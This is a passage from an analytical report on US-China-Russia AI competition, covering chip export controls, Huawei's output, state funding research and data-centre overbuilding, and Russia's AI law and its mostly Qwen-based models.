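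The rule clearly covers Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a few weeks before the rule took effect, so its next model will be the first to show any damage. The rule will probably delay that model, and the length of the delay depends on how much computing Moonshot rents abroad. If it did half its training overseas and could not replace any of that capacity, a three-month training run would take six months. Moonshot could move some of the work to Chinese chips. Its recent progress has come largely from reinforcement learning, which involves generating huge amounts of text, the task that Chinese chips already do best.

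The rule will probably do less to stop foreigners from using Kimi, because a customer in Singapore can run the open-weight model without giving Moonshot any computing power.

Washington may change course. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two directions for American policy, a bargain with China over technology or strict enforcement, but says a middle path is more likely.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

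Developers use computing power in three stages. In pre-training, which takes the most, a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, and inference is running the model to answer users. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) reported that Chinese chips were common in inference but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. DeepSeek had tried with a model called R2, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

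Chinese developers have made progress since. Chi and Xu's *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, lists several models trained on Chinese chips. China Telecom used 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips to train Xing4.1-Preview from start to finish. ByteDance said it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and Meituan said it had trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* raised the question of whether Meituan's claim was technically plausible.

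China Telecom's cluster has, on paper, the computing power of about 6,200 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. China Telecom's cluster could repeat that run in about 19 days, or in five or six weeks if its software were half as efficient. China can therefore probably train a model of late-2024 size without American chips, though American companies have since moved to far larger clusters.

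Huawei's software may improve faster than its chips. Its programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, partly because fewer leading developers have used them and reported problems. Epoch expects that to change as export controls push more Chinese work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run models on Ascend. According to Chi and Xu, each Ascend chip could earn about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate a $20,000 chip would pay for itself in 47 days. That seems too optimistic, since the figure presumably assumes constant demand and leaves out the costs of servers, electricity and staff.

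### Efficiency and electricity

A shortage also gives developers a strong reason to use less computing power. MiniMax designed its M4 model, released in December, around scarce chips. When processing a long text, M4 uses only about 0.2% of the data in its calculation at each step, and it keeps some data on cheap solid-state drives. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months.

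Yan's 55-fold figure for M4 is more than twice Epoch's 25-fold gap in chip production, but the two numbers measure different things. Yan compared M4 with MiniMax's own system from two months earlier, not with an American one. CSIS cites an Epoch estimate that better methods normally cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that pace a 55-fold gain would take more than three and a half years, so Yan's figure probably applies to particular tasks, such as handling very long texts. American companies can adopt similar methods and use the computing power they save to build larger models. Yan gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and blamed the shortage of computing power.

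Electricity is a more lasting advantage for China. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). New transmission lines in rich countries can take four to eight years to build. OpenAI has warned Washington that this "electron gap" threatens America's lead in AI.

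Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but it doesn't produce more of them, and China has far more electricity than its chips can use. Each H100-equivalent at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts before cooling, while China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts a year.

China's state support could matter more if American data centres have to wait for grid connections. If half of Nvidia's 2026 chips stood idle, Huawei's output would equal about 8% of the chips in use instead of 4%. China would gain much more if American power shortages lasted for years and Chinese factories kept expanding.

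### What Washington costs China and what Beijing costs it

China lacks EUV machines, access to TSMC's factories and foreign HBM because of foreign controls. A private Chinese chip industry with no government plan would face the same shortages. It might do worse, because private investors would probably not fund SMIC despite its low yields or memory makers through years of losses.

However, state direction had achieved little in AI chips before the export controls of October 2022. The Big Fund had been investing for eight years by then, yet Nvidia still had about 90% of the Chinese market. The controls gave Huawei customers it had not won through subsidies alone. Nvidia's share had fallen to 50% by May 2025, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

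Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases are the clearest harm from state direction. After Washington approved the H200, any further delay in Chinese approvals was Beijing's choice. Huawei's average chip in 2026 has about 59% of the H200's processing speed, so for every 100,000 H200s that Beijing keeps out, Chinese developers would need about 170,000 Ascends to replace them. Huawei can't easily increase production to supply those chips.

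Subsidies would work far better if Chinese companies could buy chips freely. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese labs could use Nvidia's previous generation of chips, which includes the H200, to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for 50% more. It expected the state to pay part of the difference. For a cluster that costs an American lab $10 billion, the difference would be $5 billion, which is more than half the national AI fund but well within the Chinese government's means.

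Beijing's caution is partly a response to American policy, so the losses caused by each can't be separated completely. Washington stopped sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That gave Beijing good reason not to let Chinese companies depend on the H200. If the push for Chinese chips gives Huawei better software and a secure supply by the 2030s, giving up computing power now may look sensible, but those gains would come too late for a developer trying to match an American model in 2027.

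Lack of capital is a separate problem. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited funds, especially at start-ups. Limited funds are a less convincing explanation for the largest developers, since DeepSeek has $23 billion to spend after its recent fundraising but isn't allowed to buy the best chips.

### Production figures that would change the verdict

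On present evidence, state support can keep Chinese developers supplied with enough chips to follow the American leaders, but it can't close the gap in computing power before 2030. The government's own target is consistent with this. According to Hart, the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, up from the 2,592 that Chi and Xu report for September 2026. If officials count in 16-bit arithmetic, the target equals the computing power of about 10 million H100s, which is less than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026 alone.

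The first figure to watch is China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch's forecast assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 30,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In an optimistic case, all Chinese makers together would reach 600,000 a month by the end of 2030. Even then, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

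More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) won't be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia unless its chips also improve. Epoch estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and will get nine times as much processing power from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia will have about 100 times as much total processing power. If Huawei matched Nvidia's processing power per gigabyte, its total would rise to about 9% of Nvidia's. To reach a quarter, it would also need nearly three times as much memory as Epoch expects.

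Huawei would therefore have to beat its own schedule, for example by selling large folded Ascend chips in volume by 2028, or China would have to build a working EUV machine several years early. A large increase in H200 imports would raise China's computing power much sooner, but that would be evidence that trade, rather than state support, had made up for the missing chips.

Huawei is also only one of several Chinese AI chip designers. Chi and Xu report that suppliers shipped about 2 million data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, well above Huawei's likely output for those months. Some came from Nvidia and some from Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. If those Chinese designers found memory that Huawei could not get, Epoch's figures would understate what China can produce. If they compete with Huawei for the same memory, as Epoch assumes, their growth will add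 much less to the national total.

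## Whether state money reaches the right firms

State money can pay for engineers, data and the chips available in China, but not for chips that foreign governments bar companies from selling there. How much the money helps depends on the amount and on which companies get it.

### Counting the money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The totals come from the data company Quid, which counts deals such as venture-capital investments but not money from Chinese government guidance funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If nearly all of it came in the last ten years of that period, the funds invested about $18 billion a year, more than private investors put into Chinese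 AI in 2025.

Quid's totals also leave out what companies spend from their own profits. DeepSeek, for example, added nothing to China's 2025 figure because it took no outside money that year. The omission matters most for the companies that build data centres. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the investment firm Capital Group that large Chinese technology companies made capital investments of $57 billion in 2025, compared with $425 billion for American ones.

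The fullest estimate of Chinese AI spending is Bank of America's mid-2025 forecast. Fintech News Hong Kong reports that the bank expected 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) of AI investment that year, including up to 400 billion yuan from the government. According to Tech Wire Asia, the forecast included only $24 billion from internet companies, which was probably too low. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026) cites the credit-rating agency Moody's figure of about $65 billion for leading technology companies, though some of that spending had nothing to do with AI. Using Moody's figure instead raises the total to about $140 billion.

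A second method gives a similar total. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a Renmin University estimate that technology giants and the three state telephone companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. Adding the government's 400 billion yuan gives about $125 billion, though this may count some of the telephone companies' money twice.

| What the figure counts | Year | China | United States | US lead |
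|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | 23 times |
| Large technology companies' capital spending | 2025 | $57bn | $425bn | 7.5 times |
| Large technology companies' capital spending | 2026 (forecast) | $118bn | $791bn | 6.7 times |
| Broadest estimate, with Chinese state money | 2025 | $84–140bn | At least $425bn | 3 to 5 times |

The United States therefore probably spent three to five times as much as China in 2025, a large lead but far short of 23 times. The gap in data-centre capacity is smaller. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* cites International Energy Agency figures of 52 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2025 and 28 in China, where land and construction cost less. But many of the Chinese data centres hold weaker chips.

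China's government spends far more on AI than the US government does. The United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while Bank of America's upper estimate of Chinese government spending in 2025 alone was $56 billion. Even so, state plans won't close the overall gap. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, but Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had announced the same sum 18 months earlier and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. ByteDance, a private company, reportedly planned to invest up to $70 billion in 2026 by itself.

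### What government funds buy

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) examined the investment choices of 1,863 Chinese government funds between 2000 and 2023. Nearly three-quarters of the money went first into other funds, so the economists traced shareholdings through up to four layers of ownership to reach operating companies. They found that 9,623 AI companies had received the $184 billion that Stanford HAI cites.

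The study defines AI companies broadly, counting any company whose official registration mentions terms such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", and 1.4 million Chinese companies qualified. The average recipient got about $19 million, far too little to build a frontier model. Government funds put 23% of their money into AI companies, only slightly more than private funds did (21%).

Beraja and colleagues judged the officials' choices by counting the AI software products each company had made before it received investment. Private funds chose companies that had made about three times as many products as those chosen by government funds. But the government funds' companies then increased their output faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, so their smaller output before investment may not mean that officials chose poorly.

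Fast growth is easier from a low base. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The companies with private backing still had higher total output in 2023. Officials therefore seem to have found companies with potential, but not better ones than private investors found.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and are most prominent in poorer provinces, relative to the number of AI companies there. An engineer in an inland city may have no private investor nearby, and China's residence rules make moving harder. Companies with investors from their own region, whether government or private, later produced more software than similar companies with investors from elsewhere, so local knowledge seems to help.

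Of the 4,115 companies that received both government and private money, 71% got the government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when officials had picked a company directly than when public money had reached it through another fund, especially if the company had made little software. Investors apparently learned something from the officials' choice, perhaps that the company was good, or perhaps only that it had friends in government who could send it contracts. The study can't show which.

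The study suggests that public money reaches promising companies before they succeed. It is weaker evidence that the money makes them more successful, because officials may have picked companies that would have grown anyway, and software registrations don't show whether anyone bought the product. The commercial databases behind the study may also over-represent well-known and successful deals. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending.

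### Police cameras as a subsidy

A government can also help companies by giving them data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, using the facial-recognition companies from *AI-tocracy*. They matched the companies to about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to test whether those working for the police later make more products for shops, banks and other commercial customers.

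Any police contract brings a company money and a reputation as well as images of faces. To isolate the data, the economists compared companies that had all won a first police contract. Some worked in prefectures with an above-average number of high-resolution cameras per resident (strictly, above the median), and the rest in prefectures with fewer. The estimate is then:

effect of extra data = rise in output after a contract with many cameras − rise in output after a contract with few

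Over three years, companies in places with few cameras released about 5.8 more commercial products than expected from the general trend, while companies in places with many cameras released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data, and it equals 20% of what these companies had made before their contracts. Products for government customers rose by a further 2.9.

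Companies that won contracts in places with many cameras were older and richer on average than those that won contracts in places with fewer, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. Adjusting for age, capital and earlier output hardly changed the result, nor did excluding minor software updates.

Extra data explain only about a quarter of the rise in commercial products after a contract with many cameras (1.9 of 7.7). The rest also followed contracts with few cameras, so it could come from money, experience or the smaller amounts of data those contracts provided. The economists counted cameras but did not observe which images a company received or kept, so they cannot rule out Cheng and Lim's objection that some police contracts require companies to return the data. A company might still keep the skills it gained from working with the data, but in that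 case the government has paid for training rather than given away data.

### Subsidies to listed companies

Cash subsidies have a worse record. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) studa non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. It covers industry in general, from oil to software, and its data end well before the boom in generative AI. Listed companies must disclose the direct subsidies they receive, which rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year over the period. Research assistants labelled 10,000 of these disclosures by purpose, and a language model trained on those labels sorted the rest.

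For each company, the economists estimated total factor productivity, meaning the sales it achieves beyond what its inputs would predict:

log(sales) = a + b × log(workers) + c × log(assets) + d × log(materials) + productivity

They then checked whether productive companies received more subsidies the following year, and whether companies became more productive after receiving them. Both relationships were negative, though the second was very small. Both should have been positive if officials were choosing productive companies and helping them improve. Subsidies for research and development had no significant effect on productivity, or even on how much companies spent on research.

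Total subsidies were associated with more hiring in the year a company received them, but with lower employment a year later. Branstetter and colleagues suspect that some companies hire temporarily to qualify. Managers and consultants told them that companies use brokers, who take a commission, to find subsidies and fill in the forms. A company can therefore collect the money without changing its plans.

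The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign of officials picking winners, not that they systematically pick losers. When the economists split firms by type of owner, less productive firms received significantly more in subsidies only among those with foreign funding. Some subsidies were also meant to protect jobs or reduce pollution, so productivity is the wrong test for them.

This can be true even if government venture funds do better. The funds gain if the companies they invest in grow, whereas a cash subsidy to a large listed company gives the government no share of its success. Compute vouchers are in between, since they cover only actual spending but give the city no shares.

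Findings on small companies also depend on the method used. Branstetter and colleagues describe conflicting studies of Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology companies. Guo, Guo and Jiang compared recipients with companies that looked similar in public data, and found that grants increased patents and exports. Wang, Li and Furman used the programme's internal records to compare companies on either side of the cut-off for a grant, and found no gain in patents, survival or venture funding. The results may differ because officials know things about applicants that public data don't show. This could also partly explain the apparent success of government venture funds.

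### Idle machines in a country short of chips

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in China in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese news outlets that said up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. That estimate is high, but it fits reports of sites in western China running at 20 to 30% of capacity. A data centre that is busy 25% of the time instead of 75% costs three times as much per hour of useful work.

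Asia Financial describes China as having "a dearth of advanced chips and a glut of computing power". Both are possible because different AI tasks need different kinds of computing power. Training a large model takes thousands of fast chips working closely together, which a county with a few hundred older ones can't provide. Less powerful machines can answer users' questions, but customers want them close enough to respond quickly. Many local governments built centres that suited neither purpose, and some developers were more interested in the cheap land and electricity that came with a project.

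Duplication made this worse. Government funds often must invest locally, which helps them find companies private investors miss but also gives every province a reason to support its own version of the same business.

Beijing has tried to limit both local government investment funds and data centre construction. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds merely to attract companies from elsewhere, and to limit new funds at county level. The number of new funds had already fallen from an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018 to 115 a year from 2019, partly because of tighter rules. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the central planning agency now required proof that new data centres had a power supply and would meet a minimum level of use, and had barred local governments from taking part in small projects. Investors and officials had cancelled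 more than 100 projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

Linking existing centres could fill some of their spare capacity with small jobs, but it can't turn scattered machines into a training cluster. The minimum-use rule is more promising because it applies before construction, although a local government could meet it by sending its own work to a centre nobody else needs.

Some analysts think the waste is justified. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders also accept that many projects will fail while some succeed. Caixin Global's commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that redundant projects are less dangerous for China than investing too little. It argues that private companies will spend too little on AI because AI benefits society more than it benefits the companies that build it.

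Stanford HAI cites a survey-based estimate that by early 2026 American adults were getting $172 billion a year more value from generative AI than they paid for it. This gives some support for spending more public money on AI, but the benefit comes from people using it, so the estimate doesn't justify building data centres without customers. Lee makes a related point that state capital can pay for computing power but can't guarantee that anyone will pay to use it.

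### When private investors overbuild

American companies could waste more money than China's government simply because they spend so much more. Moody's expected six of them to invest over $785 billion in 2026. If a tenth of that proves useless, they will have wasted about $79 billion, well above Bank of America's upper estimate of all Chinese government investment in AI in 2025.

Investors may have paid for more computing than customers will want at a profitable price. According to the Caixin commentary, AI investment accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, and investors had stopped demanding extra return for the risk of owning shares. Analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC note that past technology bubbles eventually helped their industries grow, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). Fibre-optic cables laid in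 the 1990s, for example, were still useful long after many of the companies that paid for them had gone bankrupt. AI chips lose their value much faster, so a company that builds five years too early will have little to sell except the building and its power connection.

The leading AI developers also lose a lot of money. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, more than the $12 billion of revenue that Guo and Xu give for that year. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore depends on investors continuing to believe that its spending on research and data centres will pay off. The losses don't prove that those investors chose badly, since a company may sensibly spend money years before it sees a return.

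Some of those investors are also its suppliers. Of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, Amazon pledged $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Amazon rents computing power to OpenAI, and Nvidia makes many of the chips OpenAI uses. Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has yet paid for any AI. If customers arrive later, the chipmaker has made a good investment and kept a large buyer, but otherwise it loses both the money it invested and the buyer. This happened to telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent after they lent their customers money in the late 1990s.

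Long contracts spread the risk further. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from the cloud company Oracle over five years from 2027. That averages $15 billion a quarter, 50% more than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's sales stop growing, Oracle could be left with data centres it built for a customer that can't pay.

Chinese cities subsidise data centres and then give customers vouchers to use them, much as some American technology companies fund their own customers. In both countries, these sales are poor evidence of demand because the seller or its backers have paid for them. The American deals are riskier in one respect, because they involve much more money and connect the country's largest technology companies to one another.

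### Who pays for mistakes, and how soon they end

If an American data centre fails, the company's shareholders and lenders lose first. They include pension funds and ordinary savers, so the losses can spread, but the government has no general duty to cover them. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in 2025 that a federal "backstop" could help pay for computing infrastructure. A promise of rescue would have given American companies a soft budget constraint too, but Friar soon withdrew the idea after strong criticism.

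When a Chinese government fund fails, the public bears most of the loss, because local budgets provide part of the capital and state companies and banks provide much of the rest. Founders can bear losses too. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese investors, including state-backed funds, were suing the founders of failed companies under contracts that obliged them to buy back the investors' shares. Such contracts protect public money, but they make starting a risky company less attractive and give founders good reason to hide bad news.

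Private investors can quickly stop a start-up's failing project by refusing to give it more money. Large companies can keep such projects going for much longer. Meta has lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality and related products since late 2020, while its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled most of the shareholder votes. Moody's thinks the big technology companies in both countries have enough cash for another 12 to 24 months of heavy AI spending without serious damage to their credit, so lenders may not force them to cut back before late 2027 or 2028.

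In China, local officials have reason to delay closing a project, because closing it officially confirms that public money was lost. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip company backed by a Wuhan district government, started in 2017 with plans to invest 128 billion yuan. It ran short of money, and the district took it over in 2020. The company dismissed its staff in 2021 without having produced a commercial chip.

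Beijing can act faster than American investors against a whole category of projects, as it did with small data centres in 2025. This limits waste once leaders have noticed it, but a general rule can also stop good projects. American investors judge companies one at a time but often change their minds at the same time. If they lost confidence in AI, the leading developers could all struggle to raise money in the same year, while Chinese state funds kept investing.

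A crash would narrow the spending gap but might not close it. If the six American companies cut their 2026 investment by half, they would still spend 2.8 times the $140 billion that Moody's expected their Chinese counterparts to spend. A crash would also hurt China. InnoLight, a Chinese company that makes optical parts for AI data centres, got nearly 95% of its revenue from abroad in the first half of 2026.

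## What Russia's defence-led approach has produced

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of American computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet engineers could design fast machines themselves, and Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, completed in 1967, did about a million operations a second. But rival ministries and institutes had built dozens of computers that could not share software. Copying IBM could give them access to the many programs American companies had already written. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

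Historians disagree about how much the decision to copy harmed Soviet computing. Boris Malinovsky, a Soviet computer engineer who wrote a history of the field, blames it for ending promising original work. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller similarly argues that chips improved so quickly that even a perfect copy was out of date by the time a Soviet factory could make it. N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, writing in 1978, judged the decision more favourably because the copies gave the Soviet bloc compatible machines in large numbers. Both views may be right, since copying can give users better computers sooner and still leave a country permanently behind. Most Russian AI developers now make a similar trade-off, but they build on models that a Chinese company gives away.

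### Who steers Russian AI

President Vladimir Putin's office sets the direction for AI development. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a May 2024 decree made "technological leadership" a national goal and named drones, self-driving vehicles and AI as priorities. The 2019 national AI strategy, revised in February 2024, sets 2030 targets for that goal. Moscow is also creating a presidential commission on AI and a National AI Headquarters that ranks above the ministries.

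Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, is the main civilian AI developer and hosts AI Journey, the conference where Putin speaks about AI every year. Its chief executive, German Gref, was Putin's economy minister until 2007. According to Prime's *Путин выступил на конференции Сбера* (2026), the audience for Putin's speech on 26 November 2026 included a deputy head of the presidential administration, the ministers for the economy and digital development, the mayor of Moscow and the head of the oil company Gazprom Neft.

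Yandex is private, but the state has long had a way to influence it. In 2009 the company gave Sberbank a golden share that could block the sale of a large stake, and a foundation took over that role in 2019.

Companies in the state defence corporation Rostec make microchips, infrared cameras and radar sensors for drones and do some AI research, according to *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, a study of 106 Russian companies and institutions by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur. The defence ministry created its own AI department in 2022 and a drone centre called Rubicon in 2024. The ministry's ERA technology park on the Black Sea supports military start-ups.

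### Ownership, pressure and money

Chinese state bodies own small stakes, or none, in most of the country's AI champions. The Russian state owns far more, often through several layers of companies. *The Kremlin*, an essay from the Indian think tank Gateway House, traces control of the social network VK to companies linked to the gas producer Gazprom. These companies hold 68% of the firm that controls VK, and the state owns 50.2% of Gazprom. The state's financial share of the controlling firm through Gazprom is therefore at most about 34% (0.502 × 0.68), but a majority at each level is enough to decide who runs VK.

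Owners who oppose the state can lose their companies. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of the digital bank Tinkoff, criticised the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and says the Kremlin then forced him to sell his 35% stake without negotiating. The buyer was Interros, the billionaire Vladimir Potanin's group. Kiselev blames this kind of insecurity for Russia's lack of commercial technology.

The state also subsidises technology companies. Skolkovo, a government technology hub near Moscow, exempts promising start-ups from tax and offers grants of up to $5 million to companies that find other investors. The National Technology Initiative, another state programme, helps to found companies and often absorbs their losses. Gateway House sees this as encouragement for research, but it is also almost a textbook case of a soft budget constraint, in which companies can expect the state to cover their losses. Neither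 programme provides nearly enough money to build a large language model.

### A law with two kinds of model

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed Russia's first comprehensive AI law in July 2026. Under the law, a model is "sovereign" only if a Russian company develops and deploys all of it, controls every stage and stores the data in Russia. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), the law also recognises "national" models, which may contain open-source foreign components. Developers can therefore legally keep using open-source Chinese models.

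Most of the law's demands on developers are light. Labelling AI-generated content is voluntary, and training on publicly available data does not infringe copyright. But Gateway House reports that AI systems must reflect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and that officials will certify some models as "trusted" after a security check and favour them in state purchasing. Because the Russian state is such a large customer, this preference can influence a developer about as much as a licence. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes the result as state control over domestic models, which Moscow now wants to export.

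Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, argued that the law would cement a monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex and lead to "the collapse of the domestic AI industry". She speaks for companies that would lose from such a monopoly, and collapse seems too strong a prediction. Her complaint about competition is more convincing, because Russia has only two serious developers, while China has at least ten and can withstand the failure of several.

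### Models that begin as Qwen

Sergey Boyarsky, who presented the bill, told the Duma that three countries were competing in AI: China, the United States and Russia. But in its own strategy, the government names only the US and China as leaders, admits that Russia has limited computing power, and concentrates on applying AI.

Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested the main Russian models and concluded that all but Sberbank's GigaChat were built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The table gives the results as bne IntelliNews reports them.

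| Developer | Model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | GigaChat | Its own training, with a design inspired by DeepSeek V3 |
| Yandex | Alice AI | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff) | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
| MTS, a mobile operator | Cotype | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Wildberries, an online retailer | BerryLM | Qwen |

Yandex confirms in its technical documentation that it started with Alibaba's trained parameters and trained them further. Developers normally start with random parameters, which contain no knowledge. Yandex says that starting with Alibaba's took "an order of magnitude less time", or about a tenth as long.

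This is a sensible way to build a Russian assistant, and many companies elsewhere do the same. But it makes Yandex dependent on what Alibaba chooses to publish. Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Max. If it stopped publishing, Russian companies could keep using the versions they have but would have to improve them alone, with far fewer chips.

GigaChat avoids that dependence, but in Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests it failed some fairly basic tasks.

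### GigaChat 4 and the AI Journey conference

Sberbank released GigaChat 4 at AI Journey in November 2026. It can plan a task, use other programs, check the result and correct its mistakes. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, says the model can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. In one test, it adapted a Mario game to run on a Mac without the game's source code. Sberbank told CNews for *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) that the world's leading models could already work this way and that a Russian one now could too.

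Sberbank compared GigaChat 4 with four Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral, but none from the US. Sberbank reported that GigaChat 4 was among the leaders overall. It scored highest in Russian conversation, with 86 points to 82 for Qwen 3.5, and tied for first in general tasks with a smaller DeepSeek model, at 87.

Even at face value, these scores would put Russia well behind the United States. One of the rivals was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found about eight months behind the American frontier in April. If GigaChat 4 matched that model seven months later, it was about 15 months behind. A match with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 would mean a shorter lag. But the tests developers choose have tended to overstate Chinese models' abilities, and the same is probably true of Russian ones. Sberbank has published GigaChat 4's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use the model,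 so outsiders can check the scores.

Money also limits what Sberbank can do. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель* (2026) reported just before the conference that experts put the cost of developing Sberbank's coming model, the largest in Russia, at 4 to 6 billion roubles ($49 million to $73 million at that week's exchange rate). OpenAI spent about $45 million a day on computing in 2025, though that covered serving customers as well as research.

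Putin's speech was mostly about independence. He said Russia must not end up where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026). He proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036, as Izvestia's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»* (2026) reported. He also wanted public-private partnerships to build data centres and nuclear plants to power AI, according to headlines carried alongside Коммерсантъ's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026), but none of these proposals would supply the chips.

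Russia has achieved more in using AI than in building large models. Gateway House cites MosMedAI, a state platform with 17 services that help radiologists read scans, and says it operates in 74 regions and 2,000 hospitals. It concludes that Russia has a functioning AI industry despite some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed. That fairly describes services for Russian users, but Gateway House goes too far in calling the whole system sovereign "from chips to foundation models", because most of the models are adapted from Qwen and most of the chips are foreign.

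### Too few chips and too little power

All Russian companies combined have budgeted $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews. That is 0.2% to 0.4% of the roughly $650 billion that the four big American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The American figure also covers buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Russia, but correcting for this would not narrow the gap much.

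Russian companies also struggle to buy chips with the money they have. For years they bought Nvidia servers through intermediaries in other countries, but this trade fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so dozens of servers contain a few hundred chips. Nvidia can now use delays in network signals to estimate which country a chip is in, and can block chips in Russia.

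Russian buyers face a wait of years for chips from China, the obvious alternative supplier, because Chinese chipmakers serve customers at home first and Huawei can't make enough even for them. AI chips from the Russian designer Baikal should arrive in about 2029 or 2030, but they already lag behind Nvidia's current products.

The government's 2030 target is correspondingly small. According to CSIS, the strategy would raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop. One exaflop is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, or very roughly 25,000 in the more demanding 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. Huawei's Horinger campus alone has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

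Electricity is short where developers most want it. Utilities in the Moscow region refuse to connect new data centres because they have no power to spare. Russia's data centres, including those not used for AI, have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as xAI's campus outside Memphis.

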